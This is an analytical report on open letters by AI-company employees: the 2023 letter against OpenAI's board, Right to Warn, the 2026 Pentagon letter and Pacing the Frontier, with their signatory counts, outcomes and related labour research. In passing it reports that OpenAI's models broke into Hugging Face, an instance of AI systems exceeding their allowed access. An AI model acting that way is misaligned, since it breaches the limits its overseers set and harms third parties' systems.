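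The letter did not strengthen OpenAI's safety commitments and may have weakened one of them, the Charter. The Charter depended on a nonprofit board that could overrule the business, and the staff had just forced out a board for doing so. In the letter, they complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That statement had some basis in the Charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project. The directors had not accused Altman of breaking the Charter, so the staff were not rejecting it by signing. But any later director who considered enforcing it against the company's commercial interests would know that the staff might walk out.

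The same tactic would be hard to use to defend a safety commitment. If staff had threatened to leave in May 2024 unless the Superalignment team got its 20% of computing power, they would have had no offer of jobs for everyone, and success might have lowered the value of their shares by taking computing power away from products. The company could also have agreed and then fallen behind again the next quarter, a risk that doesn't arise when the demand is for directors to resign.

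### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Only five still worked at either company, and the four at OpenAI stayed anonymous. OpenAI had well over 1,000 employees by then, so those four were less than 0.5% of its staff.

The June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements silenced them and whistleblower law covered only illegal conduct. It asked companies to accept four principles, which companies and legislators have adopted unevenly.

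| Principle | What companies have done | What the law now provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements against criticism over risk, and no loss of vested equity for it | OpenAI dropped its clause in May 2024, before the letter. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its RSP. Google was still reviewing its clauses in late 2026. | No AI law covers this directly. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | Anthropic has an anonymous internal channel. | SB 53 requires an internal channel for covered employees. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. |
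| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, regulators and independent experts, as long as trade secrets are safe | Some employees do so without being punished, but written guarantees are rare. | California protects reports to officials and certain colleagues, but not to the press or outside experts. |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other routes have failed | No leading company appears to have agreed. | UK and EU law sometimes protects this. California law does not. |

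The last principle is the most demanding. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, defined confidential information as anything a company has not made public. That includes trade secrets, but also internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A company might accept that an employee could publish a memo about a skipped safety test. It is much less likely to agree in advance that she could publish part of its training method, even as a last resort.

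OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline, but it did not sign up to the principles. The letter may have had more effect on legislators. Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee that September, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill the following May, though it has not passed. SB 53's protection for covered employees partly filled the gap the signatories had described, but the letter may not have prompted it. California's legislators had included whistleblower protections in an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and OpenAI's exit agreements had already made the problem widely known.

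OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak in October 2026, by his account because of how he had communicated with METR. METR is the kind of independent organisation the signatories had in mind in their principle about outside experts. If OpenAI had accepted that principle, Korbak could at least have cited a promise the company had made to its own staff.

### The Pentagon letter

In late February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use its models. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was playing the two companies off against each other, and that this could work only while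 staff at each company were unsure what the other would do.

The organisers verified each signature but let people stay anonymous. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatories from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gave 573 and 93 two days later. By Axios' headcounts, those later signatories were about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put the total at close to 900 by 10 March.

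The Alphabet percentage understates the support among people who build AI. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to ask for the same limits, The Decoder reported. Unions and other worker groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also published a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

The common front they wanted lasted about a day. On Friday 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement. Google signed its classified contract two months later.

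OpenAI denied that it had given in. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it had kept three red lines against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen the limit. It also said it would keep the models out of weapons by running them only on its own cloud, with its own safety filters. The protection depends mostly on OpenAI's control of the system, because the contract forbids little that the law allows.

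After widespread criticism, Altman asked the Pentagon to reopen the agreement. On 2 March, OpenAI published new wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. Axios reported that the original wording had covered only "private information", which would have left purchased location and web-browsing data unprotected. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman told staff that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

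This is the clearest concession in the episode, but the staff were only one source of pressure. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) describes criticism from outside experts and customers switching to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. The Pentagon may also have given up little in the change. An official told Axios that it showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

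Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that the new wording did not address autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them. OpenAI has published only part of it, so most employees have to rely on the company's account of the rest.

In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. They warned that punishing the company would damage the whole American AI industry. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two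 to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Nothing suggests that the brief decided either case.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted only to make sure the option would exist, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

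The number of signatories soon reached 1,171 and later passed 1,290. A copy of the launch-day list, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 people on the list were anonymous, even though several of their bosses had signed. By that evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These percentages are approximate because the tally used headcounts from LinkedIn and divided all of Google's signatories by DeepMind's staff alone.

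The executives who signed included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Other signatories included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

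#### Can a letter that management supports constrain management?

The signatories asked nothing of their employers, so the companies could endorse the request without changing anything. In its endorsement, OpenAI referred to a need that might arise "at some point in the future". A month after the statement, the company started training a much more powerful model.

The signatories had good reasons to address the government. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, a difficulty Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when explaining why he signed. The signatories also wrote that no company could easily slow down alone. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the startup Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Such a commitment would have constrained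 the companies much more.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the statement "softpedaling". He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let the public think of security breaches when the signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior people. Both are probably right. Employees can get a chief executive to sign if they ask for something he already wants, but recruiting executives means compromising on the wording.

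The statement could still constrain management indirectly, because staff could quote OpenAI's endorsement if the company later lobbied against a bill to create such tools. Schulman also thought the statement would establish "common knowledge" that people at rival companies shared the concern, which makes it easier for each of them to speak up.

The best evidence that the statement had an effect is what some signatories did next. In September, Pachocki called for a slowdown and Amodei published a plan for one. By December, Kaplan had answered Pachocki's proposal with a paper on how to measure when a lab should hold back, the sort of technical work that the signatories had asked governments to support. However, Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown before the statement, and Amodei gave other reasons for his plan, so the statement may only have recorded what these executives already thought.

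The company pauses are even harder to attribute to the statement, because OpenAI's pauses in July and September both followed security failures. The White House Accord of 29 September did not meet the request either, since its published terms do not include an international effort to pace AI. Four months after the statement, the US government does not appear to have started such an effort.

### What research on tech workers adds

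Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), examined a decade of protests by people who work on AI. They divided the handling of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides what to do, and the organisation responds. They found that workers claim a say because they are subject to the system themselves, want control over what they make, or know the system better than outsiders do.

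The signatories of Right to Warn and Pacing the Frontier relied on their inside knowledge, while those of the Pentagon letter wanted control over what they had built. An employee who objects to a lapsed commitment can also argue that the company made her a promise before she joined. None of the four letters rested on that argument. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, and no public letter from its staff seems to have followed. Two days later, hundreds of employees at other companies were supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. An outside threat to a company's principles may unite its staff more easily than a change by its own leaders, whose reasons many of them accept.

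In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), William Boag, Harini Suresh and colleagues classified 150 documented collective actions by tech workers and studied several successful campaigns in detail. They argued that employees can counterbalance a company's pursuit of growth and profit, and that workers have barely tried some kinds of action. The detailed cases show how a campaign can succeed but not how often campaigns do, because the researchers chose them for their success. A list of documented actions also leaves out pressure that stays inside a company.

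Belfield's point about scarce skills fits the 2023 letter best. Scarce skills give employees power over management only if they are prepared to withhold their work, and the signatories of the three later letters did not threaten to. A letter without a threat can still embarrass a company, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other embarrassments the same week, such as OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

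| Letter | Signatories | What they won | How long it has lasted | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff against the board (November 2023) | 747 of 770 (97%) | Altman's return and a largely new board | Three years so far | Microsoft's job offers, investors' pressure and the value of staff equity |
| Right to Warn (June 2024) | 13, including 4 current OpenAI staff | No company accepted all four principles, but California law now covers parts of two | Since January 2026 | The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, and an earlier California bill |
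| Pentagon letter (February 2026) | Nearly 900 (about 0.3% of Alphabet and at least 0.9% of OpenAI on 28 February) | Tighter surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract, but no joint refusal | The wording since March 2026; the common front, about a day | Lost customers, outside criticism and the low cost to the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | 1,134 at launch (about 10% of Anthropic and 3% of OpenAI) | Endorsement by two companies, but no international effort | Since July 2026 | The Hugging Face incident, and views that executives already held |
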